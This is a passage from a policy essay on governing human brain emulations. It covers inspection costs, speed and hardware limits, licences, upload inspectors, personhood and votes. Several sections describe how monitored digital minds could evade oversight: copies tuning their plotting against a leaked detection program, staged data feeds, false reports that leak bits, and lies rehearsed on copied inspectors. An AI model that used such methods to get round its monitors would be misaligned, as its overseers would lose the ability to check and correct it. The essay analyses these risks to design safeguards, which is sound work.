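Even with a perfect log, a regulator would not know what the copies were saying to each other unless somebody watched or read it. The engineer's 1,000 copies live 100,000 subjective years in each calendar year, and 1% of that is 1,000 years of 8,760 hours each. An inspector who works 2,000 hours a year and watches at human pace would need more than four years to review one subjective year, so reviewing the 1% sample each year would take about 4,400 full-time inspectors.

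| Aggregate | Subjective years lived per calendar year | Inspectors needed to watch 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 copies at 5 times human speed | 500 | About 22 |
| 1,000 copies at 5 times | 5,000 | About 220 |
| 1,000 copies at 100 times | 100,000 | About 4,400 |

If inspectors watch a random 1% of conversations, the chance that they see at least one of the n conversations needed for a plot is 1 − 0.99^n. That is 63% for 100 conversations but 10% for ten, and copies who think alike may not need many. Inspectors also have to recognise the plot when they see it, which could be hard when two copies of one person are talking in half-sentences.

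Human inspectors would mostly discover crimes too late to stop them, because the copies live through another 33 days while an inspector watches an eight-hour recording. The recordings would still help to convict an owner afterwards.

Paying 4,400 inspectors $100,000 each would cost $440 million a year. At a price of $100,000 per subjective year of the engineer's work, the aggregate would earn $10 billion, and a 4.4% levy would cover the inspectors. If competition drove the price down to $1,000, inspection would cost more than four times what the aggregate earned.

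Software could do most of the reading. If a program checked everything the copies say and raised a false alarm for one hour in 10,000, it would produce about 88,000 false alarms a year. 44 people could review them all, spending an hour on each. That is far fewer people than it would take to read everything, and it would be enough if the program catches what matters. But an operator who got hold of the same program could test the copies against it until they learned to plot without setting it off.

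### Limits on hardware and speed

A regulator could keep an aggregate small or slow instead of watching it closely. A hardware cap limits how much computing power any one owner may use for uploads. Inspectors can check it largely from outside, which makes it one of the cheapest rules to enforce. Owners could get around it by renting machines abroad or dividing their own among front companies. The regulator would also have to lower the cap whenever the software improved, which would give owners a reason to keep improvements secret.

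A speed limit would more directly help the regulator keep up with uploads. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom (*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, 2020) expect that humanlike digital minds could eventually think at least thousands of times faster than people.

The speed limit would barely affect some owners. A firm that answers customers' letters could run 20 copies at five times human speed instead of one at 100 times, and do the same amount of work on the same hardware. But the limit would greatly slow research in which each step depends on the one before, since extra copies can't start the second step until somebody finishes the first. Firms doing that kind of research would be the most likely to cheat or move abroad, so a government might have to license a few faster uploads under closer supervision.

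Limits on speed also raise a question of rights. Sandberg told Gizmodo that emulations might have "time-rate rights", such as a right to live in real time. An upload who ran at a tenth of human speed would miss most of her children's lives. This is a good argument for a minimum speed, but it does little to support a right to run a hundred times faster than everyone else.

### Licences and expiry dates

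A regulator could require a licence for each copy and require emulation software to block unlicensed copies from starting. Operators could evade this rule by running leaked software without the check on unregistered machines. A separate application for each new copy would also be impractical, since an operator who restarted 1,000 copies every 22 hours would need about 400,000 licences a year. A simpler licence would set how many copies an operator may run at once and which saved states they may start from.

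Alterations need separate permission, because an edited upload may no longer be the mind that the regulator licensed. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest letting an earlier saved state of the same mind observe a change's effects and then approve or veto it. The earlier state would know the mind better than most judges could. But the original scan should have the final say. Otherwise, an operator could look for the saved state most likely to agree, and if each version approved the next, many small changes could add up to one that the original would have refused.

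With expiry dates, the copies would pause unless the regulator regularly sent a signed renewal, so an aggregate could not keep running merely by tying the regulator up in court. Even daily renewals would give copies running at 100 times human speed up to 100 subjective days between checks. Renewals every 15 minutes would reduce that to 25 subjective hours.

Anyone who disabled the licence renewal system could stop every lawful upload in the country, including any that ran hospitals or power stations. The software should therefore pause an upload whose licence lapses, and never delete her. A paused upload experiences nothing and can resume where she left off, so the regulator could correct a mistaken pause.

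### Mixing lineages and breaking up aggregates

Governments could require that copies from several unrelated lineages approve any especially dangerous step, such as buying a large number of chips. If each of three lineages had a 10% chance of going along with a crime, and they decided independently, the chance that all three would agree would be 0.1%. In practice they would share an employer, and perhaps a grievance, so the true figure would be higher. Bostrom and Shulman expect technology to make it easier for groups to bind themselves to a common purpose, which would weaken this safeguard further. They also warn that a selfless group could spread its members over several countries and survive action by any one country.

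A regulator could use competition law to break up an aggregate that became too large. Break-ups work on ordinary companies because the new firms have different owners, who compete with each other. But ten firms staffed by copies of one engineer might keep cooperating without communicating. Competition law mainly forbids agreements between firms, and a court may find no agreement if each copy guesses what the others will do. A break-up would therefore have to keep copies of the same person from being spread across different firms, as well as dividing the assets.

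It would also be slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge ruled on remedies in September 2025. An upload running at 100 times human speed would have lived almost 490 years between those dates.

Punishment is also difficult, because the usual deterrence condition assumes an offender who minds the penalty, and a copy willing to accept deletion may not. Bostrom and Shulman propose directing sanctions at the goals of a group of such copies, or at the people who created it. A court might confiscate the aggregate's computers or give its funds to a cause it opposes. If the court could find the assets, this would hurt a group of devoted copies more than deleting a few members would.

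### Inspectors who are themselves uploads

Using uploads as monitors is the most promising answer to the problem of speed, but also the most dangerous. Ten uploads running at 100 times human speed could watch the same 1% of the aggregate that would occupy 4,400 people, because each could keep pace with one copy around the clock. They would use about 1% as much computing as the aggregate.

The joint teams that Shulman proposed for treaties between rival states show how inspection might work. Each team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and the members examine incoming data together. Each member also has a separate way to alert the outside world, so a single honest member can expose a violation. Members can send only short public messages and are reset regularly, which keeps them from passing on secrets.

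Bostrom and Shulman apply the idea to private computers. They think society will need to govern what happens on any hardware able to house digital minds, partly to protect minds that somebody has secretly copied or mistreated. Their inspector would have full access to a machine, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of everything else. It could search the homes of law-abiding uploads with much less harm to their privacy than a human inspector, who would remember what he saw.

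The reports would still leak a little information. Each yes or no carries at most one bit, so a year of weekly reports could carry up to 52 bits, about as much as a random eight-character password. A dishonest inspector could smuggle out something that short by filing false reports.

Inspectors restored to a saved state forget what they have learned about the aggregate, while the aggregate remembers what it has learned about them. If the saved state leaked, an operator could try many lies on copies of the inspector and use the one that worked. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attack perfected on one copy would work on the whole clan. Inspectors from several lineages would be harder to fool, and the regulator could replace them with newly trained ones from time to time.

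An operator might also falsify what the inspectors see. A staged data feed, like the replica servers in the alleged chip-smuggling case, could show them an innocent aggregate while the real one ran elsewhere. Upload inspectors would therefore still need humans or robots to check the building, and those visits would happen at ordinary speed.

Rival states would have to agree on who designs the inspector. If the state that is better at software designs it, the other may fear a hidden flaw. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side should design it and the more skilled side should check it, since the less skilled side is unlikely to hide anything that the other would miss. This fails if the less skilled side can't build a capable inspector.

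### How the inspectorate could become the danger

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon compares a system of uploads to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know when a guard is watching. She argues that institutions can make people's behaviour more predictable than the people themselves are. An operator who could test a person, restart them from the beginning, test them again and then put them in a carefully chosen role could take this much further than any human institution has. She acknowledges that such a system would be dystopian and that moral objections might prevent it.

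She also gives a reason to prepare such institutions early. If a country had uploads four years before its rivals and could run them a thousand times faster than humans, it would have a lead of 4,000 subjective years. A well-run inspectorate could use that time to design safeguards, but a government could use it just as effectively to make itself impossible to remove.

Shulman suggests that a state could have one loyal copy for each of its other residents. The inspectors would then be as numerous as the population they watched, and would themselves be an upload aggregate with police powers.

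A tyranny policed by loyal copies could last longer than earlier ones. Dictators have depended on soldiers and officials who might one day refuse an order, often after years of seeing what the orders did to people. Restoring a guard to an earlier state erases the experience that might have changed her mind, so she would stay loyal whether or not the government still deserved it.

This danger would be smaller if inspectors came from lineages chosen by different parties or branches of government, ran on computers that none of those groups controlled, and had no authority over weapons or chip supplies. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several groups in society jointly supervise automated security forces, with active measures to prevent a coup.

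The inspectorate's most dangerous power would be pausing other uploads, since it could use this to silence rivals and critics. A law could make each pause lapse after 30 days unless a human court confirmed it, and limit how many uploads the inspectorate could pause without permission. The second limit would hinder the inspectorate in an emergency, when thousands of copies might have to be stopped at once. A legislature would have to decide whether it was more worried about a runaway aggregate or an inspectorate that abused its power, and it would be wise to do so before either existed.

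### If uploads are persons

Most of these measures treat an upload as something to inspect and switch off. If an upload is a person, each measure needs a justification. Reading her stored thoughts would be a search and a forced confession. Staging a temptation for her a hundred times would be an experiment on someone who may not have consented.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate this problem with an imaginary emulation called Emma. A company in 2080 builds her by averaging brain scans from thousands of volunteers, then spends the equivalent of millions of years correcting her mind by trial and error. To meet safety rules, it confines her and secretly tests her in virtual environments. They identify ten ways in which making such a mind safe could wrong it, including deception, suffering and wrongful destruction. They conclude that there is a strong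 presumption against creating minds like Emma until these problems are solved, though they don't claim the problems are unsolvable.

Their argument applies most strongly to altering an upload's aims, and less strongly to watching her at work. Emma also had no earlier life in which she could consent. An adult who wanted to become an upload could agree beforehand to supervision and tests, much as soldiers and pilots accept restrictions that other people don't face.

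Requiring consent would not be enough to protect uploads from exploitation. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant person could make enough copies of herself to form an enormous exploited underclass, all of whom had agreed to their treatment. An owner could also alter a mind until it consented. The regulator would therefore need to set minimum standards of treatment that no upload could waive.

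Deletion is even harder to justify. If a regulator required the engineer's 1,000 copies to restart every 22 hours so that their values stayed within the tested range, it would be ordering about 400,000 deletions a year. A person who thinks losing a day to deletion is like forgetting an evening might accept this. Shulman and Bostrom point out that copies could be psychologically mature but very young, and able to live a long time. If dying early is a serious loss, each copy might have a strong claim to more life.

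The regulator could store the copies instead. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving early AI systems that society has restricted for safety, so that it can compensate them once the danger has passed. An upload's saved state would fill at least 30 large hard disks, so storing 400,000 a year would take at least 12 million disks. Storing only the differences between copies should take far fewer. Storage would postpone the moral question, but it would cost money, and the regulator would have to guard a large collection of files that thieves would want.

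*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) begins with emulated animals, whose moral status is uncertain, and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with that of real animals. Under this rule, a researcher who would have to give a mouse a painkiller should give an emulated mouse the equivalent. A regulator could apply the same rule to the first human uploads even if philosophers still disagreed about consciousness.

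The first uploads may also be damaged. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations whom their makers have a duty to look after. He told Gizmodo that some might have rights but lives not worth experiencing, or might be unable to express their wishes. He asked whether anyone should switch them off or store them indefinitely. A licence to attempt a human emulation should therefore require money to be set aside for the care of damaged emulations.

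### Votes and copies

If uploads are citizens, an owner could win an election by making more voters. If each upload needs 20 chips, about 11,000 chips could run about 550 uploads, more than the 537-vote margin that decided Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000. Sandberg calls this "ballot box stuffing" in Live Science, and also asks whether copies would each inherit a share of the original's property. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that when somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a country has to either regulate their creation or give up the rule of one person, one vote.

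*3. Uploading*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that each original human should have one vote and one set of rights, shared among all their copies, so that nobody could gain influence by copying themselves. This works well for fresh copies, who would vote the same way anyway, but seems less fair once two copies have spent 50 subjective years apart and come to disagree on most things. The scheme also requires a reliable register of who descends from whom, which the regulator needs for its own work.

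According to the essay, being human probably wouldn't be enough to make uploads trustworthy, since people with great power have often abused it. It suggests that uploads who want to run fast or copy themselves should accept close supervision or a loss of mental privacy in return. Linking supervision to unusual powers is more defensible than supervising every upload. An upload who lives alone at human speed is hardly more dangerous than her neighbours, so an inspector should need as good a reason to search her mind as to search their houses.

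### What present law covers

Existing law covers parts of making an upload and almost none of what happens afterwards. The main American rules on human research apply chiefly to work that federal agencies fund or conduct. They define a human subject as a living individual, so they would protect a volunteer whose brain activity scientists record before a scan, but not obviously a dead donor or the upload made from the donor's brain. Cutting up a living person's brain would be a matter for the criminal law, and Live Science reports that a destructive scan would be equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

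Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and both define it as information from measuring nervous system activity. A map of dead brain tissue records structure, not activity, so the most valuable file in the emulation process might fall outside the definition.

In The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno describes a similar gap. Regulators closely oversee biological experiments that might make a laboratory animal more humanlike, such as putting human neurons into monkey embryos, but not engineering projects with the same result. He suggests a review before each critical step, as in clinical trials, because it may be too late to recall the technology afterward. Laboratories could adopt such reviews without waiting for legislation. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, likewise holds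 in its *Ethics Framework* that the field must settle an emulation's moral status, and who is responsible for its wellbeing, before the technology matures.

Several American states have moved in the opposite direction by ruling out legal personhood for AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted such laws, and Oklahoma's lower house passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) summarises Utah's law as forbidding government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. Legislators had chatbots in mind, and a court would have to decide whether a copied human counts as artificial intelligence.

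If it did, inspectors could read and delete uploads without violating anyone's legal rights. But regulation would be harder in other ways, because an upload who was not a person could not sign a contract, own the wages that give it a reason to obey, or claim protection as a whistle-blower. Owners should at least remain responsible for what their uploads do. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, and that provision would be useful whatever uploads turn out to be.

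The bill that comes closest to banning uploads, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, doesn't appear to have been written with them in mind. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to their summary, also titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban AI systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. A good upload matches human performance by design, so even a single upload running at ordinary speed might be illegal. If Congress removed the word "match", that upload would probably be legal, though a fast upload or a large aggregate might not be.

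The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece that opposes it. One is the capacity to automate AI research, which any uploaded AI researcher would have. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and a new agency would supervise the destruction of forbidden systems. Destroying a conscious upload would amount to executing it without trial. Such a ban might delay emulation in the United States, but it contains no rules for governing uploads once they exist.

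### The least demanding powers that could work

A government doesn't need to read every upload's mind to keep control of aggregates. These powers would intrude less and might be enough:

- Registration of every computer large enough to run an upload, with attestation built into its chips and unannounced visits to the largest sites.
- A register of running copies, saved states, alterations and speeds, which the approved software keeps automatically.
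- A general speed limit of about five times human speed, with special licences for faster work.
- A limit on how many copies from one lineage, or under one owner, may run at once.
- Authority to pause an aggregate immediately, with a court hearing within 30 days and no deletion without a full trial.
- Liability for owners, and protection for uploads who report them.

The speed limit makes inspection and licence renewal manageable. At five times human speed, about 220 human inspectors could watch 1% of what 1,000 copies did, and daily licence renewals would leave each copy no more than five subjective days between checks. The regulator could therefore begin without upload inspectors, which would avoid the risk of creating an uncontrollable police force. If a country later had a million lawful uploads, watching 1% of their lives would take 219,000 people. The regulator would then have to employ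 upload inspectors, or leave most uploads alone and watch only the aggregates that controlled something dangerous. The second option seems better for everyone, provided that the register could show which aggregates were growing.

These powers depend on several conditions. Nearly all capable chips would need working attestation before uploads became cheap, and older chips without it would need to have worn out. The main countries that make and buy chips would have to apply similar limits, because a country that allowed 100 times human speed could attract the research that others had slowed. Courts would have to meet their deadlines. The holders of the signing keys would have to answer to somebody outside the government of the day, since whoever controlled the keys could pause every upload in the country.

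The weakest assumption is that a small illegal group could not do irreparable harm. At 20 chips per upload, 200 stolen chips could run ten copies of a capable person in a warehouse on about 140 kilowatts, and no regulator with these powers would find every such site. The police could deal with the copies as they deal with other gangs if they could do no more damage than ten capable criminals. But if the copies could design a weapon that killed millions, these powers would be too weak, and the government would need to inspect far smaller computers.
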